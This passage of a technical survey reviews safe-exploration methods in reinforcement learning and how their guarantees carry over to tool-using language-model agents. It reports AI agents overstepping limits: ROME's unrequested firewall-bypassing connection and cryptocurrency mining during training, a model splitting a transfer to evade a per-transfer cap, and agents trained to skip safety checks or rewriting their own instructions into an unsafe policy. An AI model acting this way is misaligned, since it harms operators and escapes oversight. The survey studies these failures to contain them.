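Under the same assumptions, the second theorem limits total regret over $N$ episodes to the order of $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ is the most information that about $N\log N$ observations could provide about the environment. The bound on average regret per episode shrinks to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. This holds in very smooth environments, where $\Gamma$ grows only as a power of $\log N$. Earlier guarantees for methods of this kind covered only the reward of the final policy, so the agent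 could perform arbitrarily badly while learning.

The safety proof works step by step. Before each action the learner takes, the rule confirms that the expected total cost would be within the budget if the baseline took over at the next step, whatever happened in between. But SOOPER hands over control only after a bad outcome, so the learner can take the same risk again after a good one.

Suppose each purge by the database agent has a 1 percent chance of destroying forty needed records, and the baseline would cost 0.2 over the rest of the night. Without discounting, the predicted total for one purge followed by the baseline is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$, so the rule allows the purge under a budget of 1. If nothing goes wrong, the cost so far is still zero and the rule allows another. An agent that plans five purges and stops if one destroys records has an expected cost of $40\times(1-0.99^5)+0.2$,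 or about 2.2, more than twice the budget.

The proof doesn't account for this possibility, so the theorem can fail when harm is rare but large. When harm builds up in small amounts, any overrun is small too. One remedy is to subtract each action's expected extra harm from the slack, whether or not harm occurs. Each purge would then use 0.4 of the 0.8 slack, so the agent could run two a night.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

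Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking, driving and swinging a pole upright. They trained each baseline in a simulator with altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, then let the agent learn in the original one. SOOPER stayed within the constraint throughout learning in all five tasks. It earned at least as much reward as any competing method that stayed within the constraint.

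They obtained similar results with other kinds of baseline:

- In a navigation task, the baseline came from 2 million recorded transitions in a simulator. SOOPER improved on it without breaking the constraint and outperformed the competing methods.
- In the pole task, the agent saw only small greyscale camera images. It came close to the best possible reward and stayed within the constraint.
- On a real remote-controlled race car, which had to get past three tyres to reach a goal, the baseline came from a simulator. After training, the car earned roughly twice the baseline's reward, and it met the constraint throughout learning in five repetitions.

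The race car also learned safely from a baseline trained on 25,000 real transitions, or about ten minutes of driving.

These are good results, but the simulated costs are averages, normally over 128 episodes, so they could hide a bad episode. The safety cost of hitting a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump uses little of the budget. The practical version of SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ, and the theorems don't cover this measure.

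Another experiment tested the baseline's two roles separately, as a fallback and as a starting point for learning. A simulated robot had to reach a goal half as wide as the one its baseline had trained on. When the fallback was a hand-written policy that only braked, the robot stayed safe but learned more slowly. Learners that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even with a good fallback.

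SOOPER's guarantee covers expected cost, so a single night could still be disastrous. Like OptPess-LP's guarantee, it assumes that every episode begins with a reset, but the database agent starts each night in the state the previous night left. Wendl and colleagues list both stricter constraints and learning without resets as open problems.

### Shields computed from a model

If designers know the environment's transition probabilities, they can calculate which actions are dangerous before learning starts. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present software that does this and connects the resulting shield to standard learning programs. It defines the risk of an action as

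$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ if the agent acts as safely as possible. Suppose a deletion has a 2 percent chance of destroying a needed record, and otherwise leads to a state with an unavoidable risk of 1 percent. The risk is $0.02 + 0.98\times 0.01$, or about 3 percent. A shield with a 5 percent limit allows the deletion, and one with a 1 percent limit blocks it.

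The shield can remove dangerous actions before the agent chooses, which requires a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. It can instead replace a dangerous choice afterwards, which works with any algorithm but can bias learning because the agent sees the results of an action it didn't choose. If every action is over the limit, the condition for a valid takeover has already failed, and a shield that removes actions allows only the least dangerous ones.

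Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in two small grid worlds, with five runs per setting. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. Shielded agents with risk limits of 1 and 0.1 percent learned early to earn a high reward and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other world, an opponent patrolled the grid, and the shield assumed it would always make the worst possible move. Only the shielded agent learned to avoid the opponent consistently.

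This kind of shield needs no baseline, because the software computes the safest policy. However, someone has to write a model of everything that affects safety. The software generates these models automatically for its own grid worlds, but writing one for another environment can take considerable effort. The software also lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small problems. The shield of Galesloot and colleagues needs less modelling, because it estimates the probabilities from data.

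Shields usually interrupt the learner for one action at a time. Jin and colleagues warn that the agent may then oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. For example, a robot might drive towards a goal behind a wall, be turned away by the shield, and then drive at the wall again. Their shield intervenes earlier, when the learner's plan would become unsafe within the next few steps. It simulates those steps with the shield active and picks the safe action with the best prospects. In grid worlds, looking a few steps ahead was sometimes enough to find the best route. SOOPER avoids this oscillation by leaving the baseline in control for the rest of the episode, which reduces reward if the danger was brief.

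### Correcting an action slightly

Some actions can be adjusted instead of replaced. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer that makes the smallest change needed to keep a measured quantity, such as a temperature, within its limit. A neural network predicts how sensitive the quantity is to each part of the action. If the current value is $\bar c$, the limit is $C$ and the sensitivities are $g$, the layer changes the action $a$ to

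$$a^* = a - \max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{\bar c + g^{\top}a - C}{\|g\|^2}\Big)\,g .$$

Other methods apply the same kind of projection to a network's weights. Suppose a data centre is at 26 °C with a limit of 27 °C, and the learner proposes to cut fan and pump power by one unit each. Each unit cut from the fans adds 2 °C and each unit cut from the pumps adds 1 °C, so the predicted temperature is 29 °C. The layer reduces the cuts to 0.2 units for the fans and 0.6 for the pumps, which lowers the prediction to 27 °C.

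The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time and that a single step is enough to avoid danger. The second assumption is reasonable for a cooling system whose temperature responds quickly, but not for the car 30 metres from the wall unless its limit includes a large margin. Dalal and colleagues left a small margin in their simulated tasks, where an object had to stay away from boundaries. With the layer, the learner never violated a constraint during training and learned faster than without it. However, they trained the sensitivity network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode early if the agent violated a constraint. On a real system, the agent would cause new violations while collecting this data unless old logs already contained them.

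### Learned recovery and reset policies

An agent can also learn the fallback policy. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy to maximize reward and a recovery policy only to reduce risk. A neural network estimates the probability of a future violation after each proposed action, and the recovery policy acts whenever this estimate exceeds a limit. Before the agent starts, the network and the recovery policy train on recorded violations, which people can stage under supervision or take from earlier tasks.

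When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the algorithm records the result as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. For example, if the database agent proposes deleting a record and the recovery policy archives it instead, the task policy learns that proposing deletion leads to an archived record. If the algorithm recorded archiving as the task policy's choice, the task policy would learn nothing about proposing deletion and might keep doing it.

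Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five other methods on six simulated tasks. They report that it traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot that steered around obstacles using camera images. But the agent's safety depends on the risk estimate and the recovery policy, and both can be wrong in unfamiliar states.

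*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a reset policy that returns the environment to its starting state after each attempt. The algorithm estimates how likely a reset is to succeed and aborts an attempt that is about to enter a state it can't return from. This is a learned version of Moldovan and Abbeel's return requirement. In experiments, the algorithm greatly reduced the number of manual resets. Thananjeyan and colleagues object that a full reset can be impractical, so their recovery policy only returns to a nearby safe state.

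### SAILR

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, an algorithm that compares the risk of the learner's action with the risk of letting the baseline act. If the action adds too much risk, the baseline takes over. Training then treats the episode as over and gives the learner a penalty of 1. SOOPER replaces this fixed penalty with the reward that the baseline would earn, so the learner can distinguish takeovers that lose reward from those that don't.

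The baseline has to be safe only from the initial state, not from every state the learner might reach. If the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result in the penalised task, Wagener and colleagues prove that its final policy has two properties, even without supervision:

$$\text{lost reward} \le \frac{2P}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{risk} \le \text{baseline's risk} + \varepsilon .$$

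Here $P$ is the probability that SAILR would at some point override the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100. If $P$ is 1 percent, the learner loses at most 2 plus $\varepsilon$. If $P$ is 50 percent, the limit on the loss is 100 plus $\varepsilon$, which guarantees nothing because no policy can earn more than 100 anyway. A baseline that can't recover from the situations the best policy enters therefore keeps the learner away from that policy. Wendl and colleagues object that the theory doesn't ensure that interventions become rare.

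In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard methods for constrained problems. But it compares one action at a time with the baseline, so many small increases in risk can add up.

### Sharing out the risk

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses this accumulation of risk by dividing the total permitted risk among the steps of an episode. The learner may take an action only if the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state would be below that step's share were a backup policy to take over immediately afterward. If the backup policy is almost free of risk from the start of the episode, the total risk stays within the limit whatever the learner proposes. With a limit of 5 percent and fifty tool calls, an equal share is 0.1 percent per call.

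Equal shares are usually too cautious, so Goodall and Belardinelli also keep a running balance of allowed risk. An action with a 1 percent chance of immediate disaster reduces a balance of 5 percent to about 4 percent, even if nothing goes wrong. SOOPER would leave its budget unchanged if the same action caused no disaster.

RECREG trains its backup policy to be as safe as possible and bases its risk estimates on that policy alone. Recovery RL estimates the risk of the task and recovery policies combined, so an unsafe task policy can make a state look dangerous even though the recovery policy could keep the agent safe from there. RECREG can also enforce rules that depend on past events, such as "never delete a record before copying it", by adding the relevant history to the state.

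RECREG's protection early in learning depends on what the designers know. If they know all transition probabilities, the agent is safe from the first episode. If the agent has to estimate them, the guarantee begins only after it has tried every action in every state often enough. For 100 states, a share of 0.1 percent and dangers that show within ten steps, the theorem requires about 10 billion trials of each action, including the dangerous ones, in each state, ignoring constants and a logarithm. A third version learns the risk directly from experience and has a guarantee only in the long run.

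On small test problems, both learning versions reached the required safety level in almost every case, measured over the last 100 training episodes. The version with known probabilities earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier method given the same probabilities, on all four problems where the two were compared directly. Each method fell just short of its safety target once, by no more than the measurement error. In the video game Seaquest, a neural-network version earned more reward than the competing methods and broke few rules, but the exact guarantees do not apply there.

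| Method | What it needs beforehand | When it intervenes | Safety during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | a safe baseline and a set of plausible models | cost so far plus predicted cost reaches the budget | expected cost near or below the budget, if harm comes in small amounts |
| Computed shield | a model of everything that affects safety | an action's risk exceeds a limit | a risk limit for each action |
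| Safety layer | records of single steps | a predicted measurement exceeds its limit | limits hold if the predictions are accurate |
| Recovery RL | recorded violations | estimated risk exceeds a limit | no general guarantee |
| SAILR | a baseline that is safe from the start, and estimates of its risk | an action adds too much to the baseline's risk | limited extra risk, if the estimates are accurate |
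| RECREG, known probabilities | all transition probabilities | an action's risk exceeds its share | a limit on the total risk |

### Is the policy safe without its shield?

Suppose a shield removes the delete tool from the database agent's options throughout training. The agent never experiences the results of a deletion, so it doesn't learn to prefer other actions. If the company later switches the shield off, the agent may delete records about as often as an untrained network would. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a dilemma, because protecting a policy from unsafe situations also prevents it from learning to avoid them.

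The S-3PO algorithm trains the policy with an "imaginary cost". A filter corrects each unsafe action before the robot takes it. The imaginary cost is how much more dangerous the next state would have been without the correction, which the algorithm calculates using a simulator. If danger is measured by distance alone, and the proposed action would have taken the robot 0.3 metres inside its safety margin while the corrected one keeps it on the edge, the imaginary cost is 0.3. Training requires the largest imaginary cost in an episode to fall to zero. The size of the correction would be a poorer guide, since the same small turn of the wheel can matter much more near a wall than in an open field. In a direct test, the imaginary cost led to fewer violations than a cost based on the size of the correction.

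Sun and colleagues prove that a policy with no imaginary cost behaves the same with and without the filter, so it stays safe when the filter is removed. The proof requires an environment without randomness, an exact simulator, and zero imaginary cost at every step, but the training method guarantees zero cost only on average. After one bad unfiltered action, the robot may reach states it never saw in training.

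In simulated navigation tasks, S-3PO had no violations during training. After each round of training, Sun and colleagues ran the policy for 10,000 steps without the filter, and the policy's average cost was close to zero. The filter also intervened less over time, and eventually hardly at all. A comparison policy trained behind the same filter, but without the imaginary cost, continued to depend on the filter.

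Leaving the filter on is simpler, and the guarantees of SOOPER and RECREG assume it stays on. Sun and colleagues want to remove it because an accurate simulator may need too much computation to run after training. If operators can keep running the filter, a policy that rarely triggers it loses little reward and is still protected in situations that training didn't cover.

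## Which guarantees survive when the actions are tool calls?

Most of the guarantees so far come from work on small tabular problems, grid worlds and simulated robots. Today the database agent would most likely be a language model, a neural network that reads and writes text. It acts by writing a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. Another program runs the call and returns the result as text.

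### The decision problem

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) formalises this process for agents that pay for each call. The paper defines the agent's state as its whole history: the instructions, the user's request, the list of tools, and every call and result so far. At each step the model writes some reasoning, then either a call or a final answer. The result of a call is partly random, and the program adds it to the history.

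In their model, a result depends only on the tool and its arguments. That suits a search engine, but a database returns something different after a deletion. *AgentBoundary* (2026), which evaluates the safety of tool-using agents, adds an outside state that tool calls change and the agent sees only in part. With a safety cost and a budget, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d, \qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t),\quad (s_{t+1},o_t)\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

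Here $R$ is the total reward, $s_t$ is the true state of all outside systems, $h_t$ is the history, $a_t$ is the text of the call and $o_t$ is what the tool returns. The agent chooses its calls from $h_t$, but the harm they do depends on $s_t$. For the database agent, $s_t$ includes every record and whether anybody still needs it, while $h_t$ holds only what the agent has read that night. The database returns the same confirmation of one deleted row whether the agent deletes a duplicate or the only copy of a contract.

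### Dynamics the agent can learn

OptPess-LP learns by counting how often each state occurs, but when the state is a text history, it almost never occurs twice. The counts therefore stay at 0 or 1, and the safety margin added for uncertainty never shrinks. As a result, the agent runs its baseline forever, staying safe but learning nothing.

Designers can group situations by a few features, such as the age of a record, and count within each group. The guarantee then assumes that deletion is equally harmful throughout a group. Suppose people still need 2 percent of old invoices and 30 percent of old contracts, and both are in the same group. If most of the records are invoices, deletion looks nearly harmless, yet a network that reads the text could learn to delete mainly contracts.

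Off-policy evaluation works even when part of the state is hidden, provided the log contains everything the old policy saw. But its weights multiply over a whole episode. A night of fifty calls, each twenty tokens (word fragments) long, has 1,000 tokens. If the new model is 10 percent more likely than the old one to write each token, the night's weight is $1.1^{1000}$, or more than $10^{41}$. In practice, the operators would have to run a fixed policy and count the harm, which supports a claim about that policy's average harm on similar nights.

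### A safety cost somebody observes

OptPess-LP also needs to observe the harm from each step. Operators may learn that a deleted contract was needed only months later, when a customer asks for it, or never. If they learn of only half of all harmful calls, an agent with a measured average of 0.9 a night actually makes 1.8, almost twice the budget. The guarantee then covers only reported harm. Cutting the budget to 0.5 would restore the original limit, but only if at least half of the harm is reported under every policy the agent tries. Training can lower that share, because it favours policies whose harm goes unreported.

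Another model can score the harm instead. Its scores only have to rank answers correctly when they serve as a reward, but their average must equal the true rate when they are used to enforce a limit. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) studies a model that answers questions about images and text, with one limit on harmful answers and another on needless refusals. One scorer overstated refusals by 0.16, so training kept raising the penalty for refusing, although the true rate of needless refusals was about 2 percent. The resulting model gave harmful answers 7.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for a model trained without either limit.

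### A fixed set of actions

The database agent has four tools but far more than four possible actions, because it can call each tool with different arguments. If the delete tool accepts a filter as well as a record number, one call with a badly written filter can empty the database. Baseline bootstrapping would treat nearly every such call as untried and leave it at its baseline probability. The tools can also change. In the setting of Liu, Tian and colleagues, the available tools and their prices differ from task to task, and new tools appear without training data.

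Rules about the form of a call survive, because a program can check them whatever the model writes. For example, the program can block every deletion that covers more than one record. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) extends this to rules about sequences of choices, such as never using test data during training. The system discards any choice that would break a rule and prompts the model for another.

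A guarantee about tool calls doesn't cover their effects. An agent without a delete tool can still use the update tool to blank every field in a record. A limit on each call also doesn't limit the total across calls. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave models a simulated bank account with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger payments. In one example, a model asked to send $2,000 sent $1,000 twice, which a filter that checks each transfer separately would have allowed.

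### Resets between episodes

Each night starts where the last one ended, so the remaining records get harder to judge as the agent clears the obvious duplicates. If people need 2 percent of the first thousand candidates and 20 percent of the last thousand, an estimate based on the early nights will understate later harm.

Developers can supply resets by training the agent on a copy of the system. The guarantee then applies to the copy, where it matters less because a deletion destroys no real data. It is more important that the finished policy does as little harm on the real system as it did on the copy. Even an exact copy of the database leaves out the customers, so a notice sent to the wrong address during training has no consequences.

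### A world that only the agent changes

Colleagues edit records, suppliers update their software, and other agents may work on the same data. If this interference follows a stable pattern, the theory can treat it as chance. A changing pattern is a bigger problem, and even MA-OPS requires the safety costs to follow a stable pattern.

Suppose the baseline's average harm can drift by up to 0.01 calls a night. The 570 nights of logs used to show that it was within budget are 285 nights old on average, so their average could be off by about 2.9, nearly three times the budget. Even if a perfectly accurate measurement put the baseline's average at 0.2, drift could use up the remaining 0.8 of the budget in 80 nights.

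Data can also change in the short time between the agent's check and its action. The agent may read at 2:00 that a customer has been inactive for years and delete the record at 2:02, although the customer logged in at 2:01. An earlier call may also still be running when the agent chooses its next one. If the agent repeats a call that sends an email, the customer can get the email twice. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, cite a finding that leading agents repeated a write in 56 to 74 percent of episodes in which the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

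### A baseline that can take over anywhere

SOOPER's switching rule has to give control to the baseline before the first call that nobody can undo. Even then, if the baseline is a language model that reads the learner's notes, it may act on a false note that the owner has approved a deletion. The baseline should therefore check the database again before acting.

The switching rule also has to check everything the agent does. A tool that runs arbitrary code can start a process that keeps running after the baseline takes over, without making further tool calls. The guarantee then covers only the tool calls that the rule checks.

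### Why spending is easier to limit than harm

A strict guarantee on spending survives. INTENT, a method by Liu, Tian and colleagues, checks each proposed call before it runs. It simulates the rest of the task as if every call succeeded, then divides each call's price by the estimated probability that the call returns what the agent needs. A call that costs 2 and works half the time counts as 4, because the agent will probably have to repeat it. INTENT multiplies the sum of these adjusted prices by a caution factor and rejects the proposed call if the result exceeds the remaining budget.

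These forecasts can be wrong, but INTENT also rejects any call that costs more than the money left. That check alone keeps every episode within budget, without counts, resets or a model of the world. It works because the agent sees each price in advance and can always stop spending. A similar check wouldn't give the same guarantee for deletions, because nobody can specify the harm of a deletion in advance and stopping afterward doesn't restore the record.

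Constrained training of language-model agents has also dealt largely with expense. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, train a small controller that supervises a cheap model and an expensive one. In each of up to four rounds, the controller can accept either model's answer or ask for another round. The method, CCPO, adapts the trust region of Constrained Policy Optimization and minimises model fees subject to a limit on unreliability.

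The controller may return several answers, which must include the correct one if any sequence of choices would have found it. This requirement must hold with a probability that the user chooses, such as 90 percent. CCPO maintains that rate by adjusting how readily the controller includes an answer. On two question-answering benchmarks, CCPO met the target and cost up to 30 percent less than competing methods.

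CCPO avoids most of the database agent's difficulties. It has three fixed actions, each question starts afresh, and the training data include the correct answers. The actions also change nothing outside the conversation, so there is no harm to limit. *Unleashing Tool Engineering and Intelligence for Agentic AI in Next-Generation Communication Networks* (2026) also limits resource use. During training, a shield predicts how much energy a flying agent's tool call would use, and if the call would exceed the budget, the agent keeps flying instead of making it.

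### Imitation first, then reinforcement learning

Developers usually train tool-using agents in two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the calls in recorded sessions, which often come from a stronger model. A common reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs the current policy several times on the same task and makes the calls from the better runs more likely.

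The policy learned in the imitation stage serves as a baseline policy, because exploration starts from it. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's ROME model, describes the imitation stage as anchoring reinforcement learning in reliable regions. But the resulting policy has no safety guarantee. Developers choose the recorded sessions mainly for completing tasks, and nobody establishes how much harm the policy that imitates them does. ROME's developers found that some of their expert sessions passed every test and still contained errors.

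A language model also assigns some probability to almost any call, including ones that no expert made. If each call has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being disastrous and training involves 50 million calls, the agent makes about 500 disastrous calls. Unlike baseline bootstrapping, ordinary reinforcement learning can make such a call more likely after a single good result. Developers usually keep the supervised model, and many penalise the learner for moving away from it, but no switching rule returns control to it when a run becomes dangerous.

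A good record in conversation can't replace a certificate either. Yu, Carroll and Bentley found that Llama 3.1 never recommended a forbidden transfer when it could only write text. With a transfer tool and the same rules, it attempted or made one in 63 percent of ordinary requests and 85 percent of ambiguous ones. Llama 3.1 is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that a test without tools can miss the problem entirely.

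Safe behavior learned in training may not extend to new tools. Kovalenko and Redchych used supervised fine-tuning to teach small models to ask for confirmation before deleting data or sending email. The behavior depended partly on the tools' names, and the models lost much of it when the tools were unfamiliar.

### Learning a tool by trying it

*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolMaster, a method for training agents to experiment with unfamiliar tools. A stronger model first produces sessions in which it tries tools on sample inputs, studies the results and then solves the task. The agent learns to imitate these sessions for 1,500 requests, then practises on 800 more with reinforcement learning. It is rewarded for using the correct format and for reaching a correct final answer.

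A model with 7 billion weights solved 66 percent of a standard set of tool-use tasks after this training, up from 43 percent. A version that learned from successful sessions without the trials reached 62 percent. On a separate set of unfamiliar tools, much of the improvement came from fewer failed calls, because the agent had already found out which arguments each tool accepts.

ToolMaster's reward does not penalize trial calls. In the terms used for OptPess-LP, ToolMaster is optimistic about reward without being pessimistic about harm. Trying a search engine on a sample query does little damage, but if the database agent tries the delete tool on a sample record, the record is gone. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, warning that the agent's exploration may be unsafe when tools have side effects such as changing data. They recommend safeguards or an isolated sandbox.

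*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) notes that standard training rewards only the final answer, so a needless tool call isn't penalized if the answer is right. The paper instead has another model judge whether each call was necessary and deducts reward if it wasn't. This would discourage idle experiments with the delete tool, but not a deletion that is both necessary for the task and harmful.

### The ROME training run

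ROME is a language model that Alibaba's teams trained to write software and operate computers. It went through further pre-training, then supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then reinforcement learning on about 2,000 selected tasks. Each task ran in its own sandbox with limited network access, a careful set-up by the field's usual standards.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. When the violations returned at irregular times over several runs, the team compared the alert times with the training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had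 started it.

*Let It Flow* reports that these actions were neither requested nor needed for any task. In the most serious case, the agent opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone bypass the firewall. It also diverted processors from training to mining. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't isolate the cause, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from the reward and how much was already present in the supervised model.

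The training metrics didn't reveal the mining because they didn't measure this kind of harm. A budget alone would not have helped. If the safety cost had counted only deleted files, for example, mining would have added nothing to it, and a policy that mined all night could have been in the feasible set. The incident also violated two other assumptions. An agent that can run code has no fixed list of actions, and these actions had effects outside the sandbox in which any check would probably have operated.

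The firewall detected the problem because it monitored the network for violations of general security rules, regardless of what the trainers had thought to measure. Afterwards, the team built tasks with hidden security hazards, and model sessions that avoid them, for later training. That should make the supervised policy a better starting point, but its safety cost would still be unknown.

### Limiting harm during training

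Very little published work limits the harm that a tool-using agent does while it trains. Several projects from 2026 train agents to cause less harm, but they do so in simulated environments and don't guarantee that every policy during training is safe.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAgentBench-2K*, use an explicit constrained Markov decision process. A language model plays a family doctor who can question a simulated patient, order tests, diagnose, treat, or refer the patient to a specialist. The safety cost counts patients the agent treats when it should refer them, and patients it refers unnecessarily. Chen and colleagues train the agent with Constrained GRPO, a Lagrangian method.

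Before training, the agent missed 89.6 percent of necessary referrals. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 83.6 percent and Constrained GRPO to 82.1 percent. Unnecessary referrals rose from 21.1 percent to 28.5 percent with ordinary GRPO and 26.1 percent with Constrained GRPO. The constrained agent made fewer errors of both kinds than the unconstrained one, but it was still far from safe. Chen and colleagues state that the method has no formal guarantee. They also capped the safety penalty to keep training stable, and a capped penalty may be too weak to enforce the limit.

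In *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning made agents less safe. The tasks in SafeTask, one of the paper's benchmarks, resemble the database agent's. The user makes an ordinary request, and the agent can act at once or first check that acting is safe. In about one episode in eight, a hidden hazard makes acting at once likely to cause irreversible damage. The table gives the percentage of hazardous episodes in which the agent did harm, both in SafeTask and in a second benchmark, CAPE-Bench. "Constrained" means GRPO with a Lagrangian limit on the rate of harm.

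| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | Constrained | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 66.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, SafeTask | 78.9 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2 | 86.3 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4 | 86.1 | 71.5 | 27.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, CAPE-Bench | 50.6 | 98.6 | 67.6 | 25.4 |

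Checking lowers the reward slightly every time and helps only when there is a hazard, so the agents learned to skip it. Raising the penalty for harm didn't help much, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group of runs by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose seven runs out of eight get a reward of 1 and the eighth destroys data and gets −10. The eighth run's rescaled score is −2.65, and it would still be −2.65 if the reward were −80. If seven runs skip the check and get 1, and the eighth checks and gets 0.95, the eighth run's rescaled score is also −2.65. GRPO then discourages the small delay from checking as strongly as it discourages destroying data.

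Dong and colleagues' method, TAP, keeps the rescaling but gives the worst runs in a group exponentially more weight. In a group of eight runs, four might check and earn 0.95, three skip the check and earn 1, and one skip it and get −10. TAP then pushes the agent towards checking about 2.6 times as hard as GRPO does. If the last run also earns 1, both methods push against checking almost equally hard.

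TAP made every agent safer than before training, and most completed nearly as many tasks as with GRPO. But TAP sets no safety limit, and on SafeTask the agents still did harm in more than half of the hazardous episodes. The constrained version probably did poorly because of how it enforces its limit, since a limit that held would have forced the agents to check more often.

The same decline can happen without any change to a network's weights. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet revised its own written instructions after seeing only its reward. In a small boat-racing game, it started with the best safe policy and had the worst possible one after two rounds of revision. A good baseline therefore gives little protection if the learner can depart from it with only the reward as a guide.

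Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, make unintended changes visible to the learner. They run each task on its own copy of a simulated system and compare the system before and after. The main part of the reward is

$$\frac{\text{required changes made correctly}}{\text{required changes}+U},$$

where $U$ measures the size of all changes that the task didn't require. Suppose the database agent has to update two fields and does so, but also deletes an unrelated record with ten fields. It gets $2/(2+10)$, or 0.17, instead of 1. A reward that checked only the two updates would be 1 in both cases.

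This makes the cost observable, at least for harm that appears in the simulated data. But it requires a complete view of the system, a known correct result and a fresh copy for every run, and the database agent has none of these on a live system. It also lowers the reward when the agent causes harm, but doesn't limit how much harm the agent may do. *RUBAS* (2026) and *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also make safety part of the reward, scoring an agent's intermediate tool calls as well as its final answer.

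*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot's policy under a separate limit on unsafe behavior, inside a learned model of the robot's surroundings, so unsafe experiments happen only in simulation. An equivalent for the database agent would need a model that predicts which records people will miss.

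## How can tools be arranged so that mistakes are contained or undone?

The database agent's operators have no model that predicts which records people will miss, but changing the tools reduces their need for one. If the delete tool moves a record to a recycle bin instead of destroying it, an operator can restore a record the agent deleted by mistake. The tool then enforces the constraint regardless of how much the agent has learned.

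### From imitation tools to real ones

An agent can start with emulated tools, so that its mistakes have no real effects. In ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2023, a language model writes the tools' replies. Kovalenko and Redchych say this reveals risky actions without consequences. But the replies only have to be plausible, so they may not reflect what the real tools would do. If deleting a customer from the real database also deletes every attached invoice, and the emulator lacks that information, the agent won't learn about it from the emulation.

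Newer test environments run actual code. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) presents LIMBO, a simulation of six services that include billing, email and a database. Every episode starts from a known state and all changes are recorded in a ledger, so a program can detect that a customer paid twice even when the agent reports success. Agents still can't encounter anything that a simulation's builders left out. For example, earlier agent benchmarks lacked the network faults that LIMBO includes, so an agent trained in those environments would never have encountered such faults.

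An isolated copy of the company's own system has the real software and records, including their quirks, but it still has no customers who might react to a misdirected notice. The isolation can also fail. Anthropic reported in September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that supposedly isolated test environments were connected to the internet. ROME's sandboxes also didn't stop it from reaching an outside machine.

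The last option is to use the real tools with narrow permissions. The operators could give the database agent an account that can read every record but change only the status field, on at most fifty records a night. The agent is now acting on the real database, so any harm the operators count is real. They miss only the results of the actions that the permissions forbid, but the permissions don't stop the agent from archiving the wrong records.

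### Declaring what a call does

A program that supervises the agent needs information about which tool calls matter. In EffectWorld, Kovalenko and Redchych's simulated office and online shop, each tool comes with a declaration of its effect, which is one of four types. Each type implies a rule. The examples here are for the database agent.

| Effect | What the call does | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
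| Pure | computes an answer from its inputs | work out a record's age from two dates | skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | looks at data without changing it | read a record | don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | makes a change that somebody can correct later | update a status field | read the data first |
| Destructive | removes data, reaches people or moves money | delete a record, send an email | propose it and wait for the user's approval |

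Whether an action counts as "write" or "destructive" depends on its consequences. EffectWorld classes sending an email as destructive, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox, because the recipient reads the message.

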